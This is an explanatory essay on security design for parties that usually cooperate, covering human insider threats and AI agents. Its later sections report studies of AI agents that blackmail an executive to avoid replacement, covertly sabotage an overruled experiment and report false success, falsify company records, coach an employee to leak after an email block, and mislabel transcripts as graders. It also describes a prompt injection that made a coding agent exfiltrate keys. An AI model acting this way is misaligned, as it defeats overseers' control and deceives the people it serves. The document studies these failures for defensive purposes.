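# Security engineering for parties that usually cooperate but might not

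## What does a security design assume about the parties inside it?

Security engineering is the discipline of building systems that keep working properly even when somebody wants them to fail. Examples include the access rules in a hospital's records system, the double signatures on large bank transfers and the encryption between a browser and a website. An employee, a company taking part in a shared computation, or an AI agent (a program built around a language model that carries out tasks using software tools) can follow the rules for months and then stop. Such a party is semi-cooperative, meaning that it usually follows the rules but may break them under conditions the designer does not fully know. This case is common, but the usual picture of security leaves it out by placing attackers outside the system and the system's own staff, programs and machines inside.

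Every design that includes such parties rests on assumptions about them, whether or not anyone wrote the assumptions down.

### Principals, threat models and trust

In security engineering, a principal is any person, program or machine that can hold permissions and make requests. A nurse, the nurse's laptop and the program that makes the nightly backup are all principals. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Economists use the word for nearly the opposite role, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, so the employer is the principal and the employee is the agent. In the security sense, the employee is a principal too, and so is an AI agent with its own login. Only this sense matters for designing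 safeguards, because permissions attach to whoever makes the request.

Engineers judge a design against a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want. In *Security Considerations Guidelines*, a guide for people who write internet protocols, Rescorla and Korver (2003) say a threat model serves to identify the threats that matter and to put others explicitly out of scope, since a sufficiently determined and well-funded attacker can defeat nearly any system. In their own model of the internet, the attacker has almost complete control of the network and can read, remove, alter and forge any packet. They assume, however, that the attacker does not control the computers at the two ends. They call protection without that assumption "extraordinarily difficult", though a designer can still limit the damage.

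The classic internet threat model assumes that the network is hostile and that the parties communicating over it can mostly be trusted. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a working draft and not a standard, Arkko and Farrell (2020) argued that this was no longer enough, partly because encryption protected traffic so well that attackers had moved to the endpoints. They ask designers to consider endpoints that are compromised or malicious, and also endpoints "whose interests simply do not align with the interests of the users". For example, a mail provider that has not been compromised may follow the mail protocol and deliver every message, but also mine the contents to target advertising.

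When a security design assumes that a party will behave, that party is called trusted, meaning that it can break the system's security by misbehaving. A party is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. A database administrator who sells customer records is trusted but not trustworthy. Since each trusted party is a potential source of security failure, designers try to keep the number of them small.

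A guarantee is a property that the design ensures as long as its stated assumptions about how the parties will behave are true. If those assumptions are false, the property may still hold by luck, but the design no longer ensures it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the language model inside an AI agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and should assume nothing about the model's behaviour. The resulting guarantees hold only if the security policy expresses what people want, the components that enforce it work correctly, and every action that matters passes through them before it takes effect. This design moves the assumptions from the model to the system around it, which engineers can at least keep small and inspect.

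### From honest to malicious

Cryptographers have clear terms for how a party might behave. They developed them for secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, hospitals might want to compute a combined infection rate without exchanging patient records. An honest party follows the protocol and does nothing more. A semi-honest party also follows the protocol, but studies the messages it receives to learn more than it should. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for any reason.

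Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* compares protocols that make different assumptions about the parties. Protocols for semi-honest parties run very efficiently but give only a weak guarantee, suitable where the participants "essentially trust each other" and worry mainly about accidental leaks. Protocols for malicious parties protect honest parties whatever the others do, but in 2007 very few of them were efficient enough to use.

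A protocol that is secure between semi-honest parties can fail if one of them deviates even once. In a protocol by the cryptographer Andrew Yao, one party encodes the whole computation as a "garbled circuit", a scrambled version that the other party can run without seeing the values inside. This is secure if both parties are semi-honest, but the recipient cannot see what the circuit computes. Aumann and Lindell point out that the sender could supply a circuit for a different function, perhaps one whose result, once shared, reveals the recipient's secret.

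In distributed systems, where many computers have to act together, engineers call a party "Byzantine" if it may do anything. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. The loyal generals follow an agreed algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". With ordinary messages, an algorithm can guarantee agreement only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

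Three generals are too few to guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". If the other lieutenant is lying, the loyal one must obey the commander and attack. If the commander sent two different orders, the two loyal lieutenants must settle on the same one. The messages are identical in both cases, so the lieutenant has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, the other lieutenant, having heard "retreat", has to retreat, so when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do different things. A fourth general makes a majority vote possible. If the design instead assumes that the generals can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, the two-thirds requirement disappears and the problem has a solution for any number of traitors, even though the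 traitors behave no better than before.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem," by Lamport and colleagues, uses treacherous generals as an analogy for broken components that send conflicting information to different parts of a computer system. "Byzantine" therefore describes behavior regardless of motive, and covers a faulty sensor as well as a saboteur.

A semi-cooperative party usually follows the rules but sometimes deliberately breaks them, which places it between semi-honest and malicious. A protocol that needs semi-honest parties can fail the first time such a party deviates, while a design that expects the worst at every step may spend resources on protection that is seldom needed. Formally, though, the malicious category already includes semi-cooperative parties, since a party that may do anything may also behave well for a year. A safeguard that holds against malicious parties therefore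 holds against semi-cooperative ones too. Researchers have looked for safeguards that use fewer resources by adding an assumption about motive, such as the covert adversary of Aumann and Lindell, who cheats but prefers not to be caught, or the rational party, who deviates only when it benefits from doing so.

### Four reasons for breaking a rule

A party that normally follows the rules may break them for gain, because of pressure or conflicting goals, because an outsider manipulates it, or by mistake. These causes are hard to tell apart from inside a computer system, even though they are distinct in theory.

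*We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, by Bishop, Engle and colleagues, describes a hospital policy that allows Yasmin to read medical records to treat patients. If she reads them to sell the contents to insurance companies, she breaks the policy for gain. But computer access rules are written in terms of accounts and actions, not people or purposes. The machine enforces only the rule that the account "yasmin" may read medical records, which permits both kinds of reading. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues don't divide people into insiders and non-insiders. They prefer to measure degrees of insiderness by how much access a person has to a particular resource beyond what an ideal policy would allow. If the concern is printed documents leaving the building, for example, a janitor is more of an insider than two employees who work from home.

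A party that breaks the rules under pressure, rather than for gain, may not want to break them. Arkko and Farrell list the case of authorities that coerce service operators to get their data. Conflicting goals can be a milder cause, as when a mail provider has to both serve its users and sell advertisements.

Bishop and colleagues illustrate manipulation with the example of Xander, who visits a website that exploits a hole in his browser and lets an attacker take over his account. The machine's record could be the same whether he knew nothing about the attack or visited the site on purpose, let it happen and pleaded ignorance afterwards.

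AI agents provide many real cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret access keys and send them to an attacker's server with "ping", a harmless-looking network command. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but the developers had mistakenly left ping off that list. The agent used its legitimate permissions for someone else's ends, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

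Honest errors are not defections. For example, a nurse might open the wrong patient's file, or an administrator might forget to close the account of someone who has left. Manipulation is harder to classify as error or defection, because somebody intended the harm, but the party that carried it out may not have.

The reason a party might break the rules doesn't matter for a component that blocks forbidden actions. The requirements in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* are the same whether the cause is outside manipulation, an error by the model or objectives that differ from the user's. For other safeguards, the reason matters a good deal. The threat of dismissal may stop a thief but will do little about typing mistakes, while more training reduces mistakes but might make the thief more competent. The reason also affects when a party breaks the rules, and that timing can determine most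 of the damage.

### Why "99% reliable" is not a security property

An agent that follows its rules in 99% of tested actions is not necessarily secure, even though that rate is excellent for many purposes. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain that if a gatekeeper correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%. They compare it with the "no-execute" bit, a hardware marking that stops a processor from running data as if it were a program. Engineers can build on that bit because it works every time. Training a model never to do something works only with some probability, which depends on the inputs the model receives. A success rate measured on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave on inputs chosen by an attacker.

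Two calculations show what the 1% can mean. In the first, the agent defects on each action with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it completes 100 actions without defecting is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it defects at least once with probability of about 63%. The probability of at least one defection passes one half at the 69th action, and after 1,000 actions the agent has almost certainly defected. If one defection is enough to cause the harm, as it was with Yao's circuit, 99% reliability only delays the harm.

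The second calculation shows how the loss depends on which actions go wrong. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are worth $10 each and 10 are worth $10,000 each, and a defection loses the full value of the action. The total at stake is $109,900. An agent that defects at random on 1% of actions costs about $1,100 in expectation, though in roughly nine runs out of ten it defects on none of the large actions and the loss is around $100. If the agent instead defects on only the ten largest actions, it still follows the rules 99% of the time, but the loss is $100,000.

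The agent that chooses when to defect does about 91 times as much harm as the one that defects at random, though both have the same score. To do equal harm, the random agent would have to defect on 91% of its actions, and someone would surely notice. Better reliability doesn't change the ratio. At 99.9%, one random defection in a thousand actions costs about $110 on average, while one well-chosen defection costs $10,000.

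Safety engineering, which protects against accidents, typically assumes that failures are random. Parts wear out and people slip, without regard to what would hurt most. Security engineering assumes that an adversary chooses the failures. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts Murphy's computer with Satan's. A reliable program has to survive random faults, while a secure one has to survive an intelligent adversary who makes things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, is the source of the second image and describes such a machine's failures as subtle, malicious and timed for the most inconvenient moment.

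One of their examples involves electricity customers, who normally cooperate. Customers bought prepaid tokens and fed them into a meter at home. One such system protected the amount of money encoded in the token but not the code for the price per unit, so people could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. Random damage to a token would hardly ever produce that fault, but a customer who wants free electricity will look for it.

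A semi-cooperative party may make random mistakes, take harmful actions that someone has chosen, or do both. An AI agent that makes scattered mistakes can read a hidden instruction that lets an outsider choose which action goes wrong. Similarly, a clerk who makes random slips when tired may make deliberate ones once in debt. Past behaviour is a poor guide to which pattern comes next, because an agent waiting to misbehave on large actions has a flawless record on small ones. Even perfect detection has limited value, because it can catch a party only when that party cheats. Aumann and Lindell consider an adversary that plays honestly with probability 0.99 and cheats otherwise, which detection can catch in at most 1% of runs.

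A designer can examine each guarantee to see whether it depends on a party's cooperation. A hospital's security policy might state both that "Yasmin reads records only to treat patients" and that "the account yasmin cannot delete records". The first is true for as long as Yasmin goes along with it. The second is true whatever Yasmin wants, provided that the access controls work and nobody has found a way around them.

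## What is known about human insiders who turn?

Researchers have studied employees more than any other semi-cooperative party. Intelligence agencies, banks and nuclear sites have collected cases for decades. These cases show in detail how people who had followed the rules for years came to break them, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely a particular employee is to do the same.

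### Who counts as an insider?

In security engineering, an insider is a party that can do harm through access it was legitimately given. Official definitions tend to be narrower, and under them a person either is an insider or is not. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers for American intelligence officers, uses the US Department of Defense's definition: a person with authorized access who uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines an insider as an adversary with authorized access, and an adversary as someone who commits or attempts a malicious act, so its definition excludes people with access who have not yet turned.

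In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a study of security failures for managers of nuclear sites, Bunn and Sagan (2014) object that the IAEA's wording leaves out people who do great damage without malice. Their most extreme example is Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist who probably mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people, but the best evidence suggests that Ivins wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own vaccine work, and did not mean to kill anyone.

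Bishop and colleagues treat insiderness as a matter of degree and measure it by comparing four versions of the same security policy. The ideal policy covers purposes as well as actions. The feasible policy is the part of the ideal policy that a computer could enforce. The configured policy is what the administrators have set up. The lowest level is whatever the running machine permits, including through bugs. An insider threat exists wherever somebody has more privileges at a lower level than at a higher one.

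This approach includes people whom a staff list would miss. Before an election in June 2006, some poll supervisors in San Diego County took voting machines home, in some cases for more than a week. No policy gave their families rights over the machines, but anyone in the house could reach them. In another of the paper's examples, a programmer works from home in Moscow, and his wife gets the same threat rating because she can sit down at the same computer.

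The degrees are more useful to a designer, since they show which gaps to close. Anyone compiling statistics still has to decide who counts as an insider, and experts have long found this hard. Participants at a meeting of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that "insider" covered everyone from incompetent users to moles planted by a foreign power. They wanted to describe each person by access, intent and technical ability. *Research on Mitigating the Insider Threat to Information Systems* (Anderson, Bozek and colleagues, 2000) reports that participants in a 1999 workshop went further and questioned whether insider personnel differ from code that is already inside a system.

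### How many breaches involve insiders?

The largest recent count is in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual report by the American telecommunications company Verizon. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, counting only cases in which data definitely reached someone unauthorized. Employees, contractors, interns and other insiders were behind 12% of them. Errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person, caused 1,750 breaches (about 8%), and deliberate misuse of access caused 766 (about 3%).

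Convenience motivated 60% of the misuse breaches, money 33%, and grudges and espionage about 4% each, so even the deliberate cases were mostly not betrayals in the usual sense. A typical convenience case is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. That is still a defection, because the employee knew the rule, but it calls for a different remedy from theft.

The share of breaches attributed to insiders depends heavily on how "insider" is defined. When an outsider logs in with an employee's stolen password, Verizon classes the attacker as external. Bishop and colleagues would call this an insider threat, because the thief now has privileges on the machine that the ideal policy denies. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, so counting those cases would raise the insider share from 12% to roughly half. Verizon also classes former employees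 as external, but in one study cited by Shaw and Sellers, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of critical infrastructure systems.

Misuse fell from 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 7% and then 3%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that employees are becoming more honest. Verizon's team gathers cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and the list changes from year to year. For the 2026 edition, the team also collected far more bulk data on public extortion campaigns and ransomware, which are mostly the work of outsiders. Adding outside attacks shrinks the insider share even if insiders behave the same. Removing external breaches equal to half the 2026 sample would raise the share of the same 766 misuse cases to nearly 7%.

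The count also includes only breaches that somebody discovered and reported. An employee who copies a customer list before moving to a competitor uses access that the job required, and the employer may never notice. Researchers can't estimate how often employees turn from a share of known breaches, because they would also need to know how many cases go unseen and how many employees had the chance.

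### What the case files contain

CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied individual cases more closely. Its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) is based mainly on the Insider Threat Study, which CERT carried out with the US Secret Service. The researchers started from known incidents and traced each insider's history back from there, so their files can show what happened before an attack.

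Sabotage has the clearest pattern. Bunn and Sagan cite a 2008 study by Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed concerning behaviour in 97% of the insiders before the attack. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute, demotion or transfer. Well over half of the insiders already had a reputation for being disgruntled. Many had also used their knowledge of the system to create access that the organization didn't know about.

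Financial crime seems to be harder to notice beforehand than sabotage. In a 2005 Secret Service study of insider attacks in banking and finance, which Shaw and Sellers summarize, the planning was noticeable in 37% of cases. In 31%, someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the plans. The two studies measured different things, since a person can be visibly angry without visibly planning anything. But an embezzler plausibly hides more than a saboteur does, because the embezzler usually wants to keep the job.

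None of these percentages is a base rate, the share of all employees who turn. The 97% is the share of known saboteurs whose behavior had worried their colleagues. A manager worried about an employee needs to know how many such employees become saboteurs, and case files can't show this because they leave out those who never sabotaged anything. They also leave out saboteurs who were never caught. Hindsight probably inflates the figures too, since people who learn that a colleague sabotaged the servers will remember arguments they would otherwise have forgotten.

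In 2000, Anderson and colleagues called for a database of insider incidents that researchers could use to build and test models of insiders. More cases would make the patterns more reliable, but researchers still couldn't tell what distinguishes insiders who turn unless the database also included comparable people who never did.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers built their critical-path model from case files of this kind. People in business and medicine already used "critical path" to mean the steps on which an outcome most depends. In the model, an employee moves towards a hostile act as risk factors accumulate, in roughly this order: predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviour and a poor response by the organization.

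Predispositions, which a person brings to the job, include psychiatric or drinking problems that affect judgement, trouble getting along with others, a record of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile interests. Of 24 convicted American spies in one 2010 study, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. The spy John Walker Jr. joined the military after he was arrested for burglary in 1955 and a judge let him choose between enlisting and jail.

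Personal, professional or financial stressors then put pressure on these weak points. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, lost his mother suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. He did most of his spying during the three years before his wife died.

Under pressure, the insider starts to do things colleagues can see, such as arguing, skipping work, breaking security rules or taking foreign trips without reporting them. Chelsea Manning posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility before she gave a large amount of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010.

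The organization's response comes last, and it can fail by being too weak or too harsh. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company. After he was caught, he said he did it because security staff had been rude to him and humiliated him.

Doing nothing is probably more common. Bunn and Sagan describe the case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had openly justified suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors. But removing an officer took a lot of work, and Hasan was about to transfer to another base, where others would have to deal with him. All his formal evaluations were positive. Counterterrorism investigators also had his emails to a foreign terrorist, but the San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was monitoring his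 later messages.

A person can leave the path at any step. Shaw and Sellers stress that support from others or a good intervention can stop even someone who shows every risk factor.

### Changing the situation instead of the person

Criminologists have a different approach called situational crime prevention, which the British criminologist Ronald Clarke and others developed from the late 1970s. Its practitioners look at one specific kind of offence and try to make it harder to commit, riskier, less rewarding, less provoked or harder to excuse, without trying to identify who is likely to offend. For example, a shop can put ink tags on its clothes so that a stolen coat is worth much less, and it doesn't need to know which customers might steal.

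Much standard security advice works this way. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005), the first edition of CERT's guide, recommends separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task between people, and least privilege, which grants only the permissions that the current task needs. Both reduce opportunity. Logging what employees do online raises the risk of getting caught. The third edition advises employers to deactivate computer access after a termination, which removes the opportunity when the sabotage cases suggest it is most dangerous.

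Bunn and Sagan describe an opportunity for theft that nobody intended to create. At a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, staff leaving the vault had to walk through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays the building next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the guards turned it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. All the staff knew this, so a thief among them would have known to choose a Thursday. Interviewing staff about their debts would not have fixed this weakness in detection.

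Rewards can also cause defections that have little to do with anyone's character. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, a contractor's guard force cheated for years on mock attacks that tested its readiness. The results could affect the contractor's pay and possibly the guards' bonuses. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors that recorded whether they had been shot. The force earned "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. Having outsiders run the tests and keep the plans secret is a more direct remedy than looking for a predisposition in each guard.

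The two approaches have since moved closer together. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* adds "crime scripts" to the model, the criminologists' term for the sequence of actions that an offence requires, from preparation to getting away. A safeguard could interrupt the offence at any of these actions.

### One spy, two explanations

Robert Hanssen, a senior analyst at the FBI, passed secrets to Russia while working in counterintelligence, the part of the bureau that looks for spies. He was convicted in 2001 of fifteen counts of espionage. Shaw and Sellers discuss his case, as do Bunn and Sagan, so it is possible to compare what the FBI would have learned from each approach.

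The critical path's predispositions are easy to find in Hanssen's case. Two generations of his family had been involved in police corruption, which he said "really lowered the bar" for him. A 2003 Justice Department review also cited low self-esteem, a wish to prove his intellectual superiority and a lifelong fascination with espionage. His concerning behaviour included hacking into his supervisor's computer to get sensitive information. The organization responded poorly, leaving him in place even though his activities often raised alarm.

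Hanssen's stressor is harder to identify. The review's list of motives, as Bunn and Sagan give it, includes the money he would earn but no bereavement, demotion or financial crisis. He therefore fits three of the four steps well, and even that fit partly reflects hindsight, since many people with corrupt relatives and low self-esteem never sell secrets.

A situational analysis begins with a different item on the same list, Hanssen's confidence that he could "get away with it". His job gave him good reason to think so. He could search the FBI's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. If he felt close to getting caught, he changed how he contacted the Russians. He also knew which career moves would have led to a lie-detector test, and avoided them.

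Each of these advantages suggests a countermeasure. For example, the database could alert a separate office when employees search for their own names, and the bureau could tie security reviews to the secrets a person can see instead of to transfers. Bunn and Sagan conclude more generally that the people who know most about an organization's defences need especially strong review. Nobody has to suspect Hanssen in advance for these checks to be run, but somebody he can't influence has to run them, and he would have looked for ways around them.

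### Can anyone predict who will turn?

Researchers cannot predict with much confidence which insiders will turn. Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established". They accept that everyone experiences stress and that only a small minority of people with the relevant predispositions go on to do harm. One study they cite found that 78% of insiders had at least one negative event at work before contacting a foreign government, and 92% before handing over protected information. But the events included poor performance reviews, stressful workplaces and problems with other people. Most honest employees would probably report at least one of those over a few years, and Shaw and Sellers give no figure for honest employees.

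The order of the steps is also uncertain. The article supports it only with an unpublished manuscript from 2010, and lists whether events happen in that order among its hypotheses for future research. The article also suggests giving employees points for each risk factor and comparing the totals with known cases. Because so few employees turn, even a fairly accurate score would mostly flag people who would never turn.

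Some insiders who turn would still get low risk scores. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee of a Russian nuclear facility when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with a long record of alcohol problems, passed lie-detector tests while spying. Screening may still be worth doing because it can keep out some people with obvious problems, but it is a weak basis for trusting everyone who passes.

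Defenders of the critical-path model can reply that its main purpose was never to predict individuals. Shaw and Sellers present it as a way to assess employees who have already come to someone's attention and to decide which cases to investigate first. For this, the model only needs to help a manager respond sensibly to a person who is clearly in trouble, rather than pick out one future spy among thousands of staff. Many sensible responses are worthwhile even if that person would never have harmed anyone. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work and dealing with bullying bosses, and consider all of these fairly cheap.

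This is the best use of the model, but the evidence for it is weaker than the case histories suggest. A spy's file can show that managers ignored a warning, but not that acting on it would have prevented the spying. People whom a good manager turned back never appear in the files. Bunn and Sagan also admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement raises the chance of something as serious as nuclear theft.

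A response is easier to justify when it changes what the person can do. After Manning's demotion and a violent episode, and with a discharge already planned, the Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified information. It could have suspended that access without judging whether she was likely to leak. Verizon similarly recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to the most sensitive data who resigns or loses their job. In Verizon's data, this check has uncovered numerous breaches.

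Shaw and Sellers also claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but coercion is the clearest exception. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Neither a background check nor a happier workplace could have prevented this robbery. The bank would have needed a limit that held even when both managers were trying to open the vault, such as a time lock that neither could override.

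## Are AI agents semi-cooperative in this sense?

Researchers can place the same AI agent in the same invented workplace many times, change one detail, and see what difference it makes. Nobody could test Robert Hanssen this way, by putting him back in the FBI a hundred times, with and without the prospect of money, and counting how often he spied. Researchers have run such experiments on AI agents since 2025, and in 2026 the companies that build the models also reported agents breaking rules on real computer systems.

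The evidence supports calling AI agents semi-cooperative. They follow their rules nearly all the time in ordinary work but sometimes break them under conditions their developers did not foresee. How often they break them varies so much with the situation that no single rate is very informative.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. In the best-known scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive planned to replace Alex the same day with a model that had opposite aims, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the researchers wrote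 the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement.

Most of the models blackmailed the executive. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96 times, GPT-4.1 80 times, DeepSeek-R1 79 times and GPT-4o 15 times. Llama 4 Maverick never did with the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then did it anyway, so these were mostly not errors.

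In another scenario, the model could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a supposed competitor. This time the emails guaranteed that the model would not be replaced, so the only pressure to leak was the conflict between its goal and the company's new strategy. Every model leaked the blueprints, at rates ranging from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others.

The researchers then removed both the threat and the conflict. In those control runs, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was one leak, by Llama 4 Maverick. The files on human saboteurs don't include this comparison of the same party with and without the pressure. The pressure clearly caused the misconduct in these scenarios, but the experiment can't show how often a real agent would face similar pressure.

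Anthropic also tried forbidding the behaviour in the model's instructions, which works only as far as the model cooperates. The added rules included one against using personal affairs as leverage and one against giving confidential information to outsiders. With these rules, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%.

Those models are now old, and their successors do much better on the same test. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing in it, although Anthropic does not consider the problem solved. Developers can train against a failure they know about, so better results on this test don't show how the newer models behave in situations they haven't been trained for.

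### Open and secret disobedience

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such situations. They invented workplaces in which a failure would matter and had an AI "auditor" play the people and computer systems around the model under test. They read the transcripts themselves and kept the scenarios that produced striking failures. They then ran each scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the transcripts by outcome, to estimate how often each outcome occurred.

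In one scenario, the agent works on a research team at an AI company. The team plans an experiment that the agent believes would remove another model's ability to say it withdraws consent. The agent has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post in the discussion channel. In the run the study describes most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions before release, and later wrote that it "actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

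If the agent were human, this could be a case history from the critical-path literature, with a grievance, visible objections and a clumsy response by the organization. The project lead took away the agent's permission to comment but not its permission to change the experiment, much as the US Army took away Chelsea Manning's weapon but let her keep her access to classified files.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authority in 19 of its 20 runs, and 11 of those interventions were covert. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, but in 70 of those runs (35%) they openly overrode the team by stopping or altering the work and telling the team so.

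An open intervention is still a defection, because the agent had no authority to block or change the work and could legitimately have refused the task instead. But it is far less dangerous to the team than a covert one, because people who know what the agent did can reverse it.

The same study included a scenario in which a startup founder wants help hiding from his investors a payment to himself, and another in which an agent believes its employer is misreporting a safety result. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 for the twelve models Lynch and colleagues tested in all three scenarios.

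| Model | Research project: covert intervention | Research project: disclosed intervention | Fraud: altered company records | Safety result: sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
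| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Grok 4.3 hardly ever overrode the research team, but it altered the founder's records in 19 runs out of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overrode the team in more than half its runs but never altered the records. A model that does whatever its user asks will respect a project lead's decision and will also help a fraudster. Whether an agent has defected therefore depends partly on whose rules we judge it by. The founder got what he asked for, but under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse such requests.

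Even the same model could behave differently across runs of one scenario. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs, refused in others, and in still others used his laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop acting.

The study's low figures for sending information outside exclude anything that a human sends with a model's help. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant called Atlas, raised its concern with the team and then with the company's leadership, which reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Atlas accepted this at first, but when signs of a cover-up appeared after the release, it tried to email outside auditors. The system blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, laid out ways to get it to outsiders and helped her word a public question. A run like this scores zero in the study's count. The block on outgoing email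 worked as designed, but the information still got out through an employee it did not cover.

### A wrong label for a good cause

Companies increasingly use models to grade other models. Lynch and colleagues tested whether a grader would misreport another model's behavior. They took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would support mass surveillance. The grader had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

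The grader's prompt also included a description of how the company would use the label. When an accurate label would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview labeled the transcript incorrectly in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it was wrong in 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both cases, so the consequence must have influenced the labels.

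With a stricter definition of the labels, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 6.7%, largely because the model now declined to give a label. Refusing is permitted, and a designer can handle it. Under the original definition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still returned the wrong label in 26.7% of attempts, even with an explicit option to decline.

Claude models never acted covertly in the research project, but as graders they often concealed a fact to protect an outcome they favoured. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that secretly sabotaged the project, mislabelled only 1.1% of the transcripts when honesty had the same consequence. Good behaviour in one setting is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another. The results don't show that Gemini is the more honest grader in general, because the researchers picked topics that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

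The result also bears on the study's own method, because GPT-5.5, which sorted the runs in the table, mislabelled 11.1% of the transcripts under the same conditions. The published error bars cover only the sampling error from drawing 20 runs, not the judge's mistakes. Sampling error alone is large. Claude Opus 4.7 intervened in two of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and a zero in the table does not prove that the true rate is zero.

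### How much can a staged scenario prove?

Critics object that researchers can get nearly any result by writing the right story. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned against treating the Atlas scenario as a prediction of behaviour in a real workplace. He also said that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous, because it presents itself as the company best placed to handle them. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, replied that accountability remains a problem however the scenario came about, because nobody had told Atlas to leak or coach somebody else into leaking.

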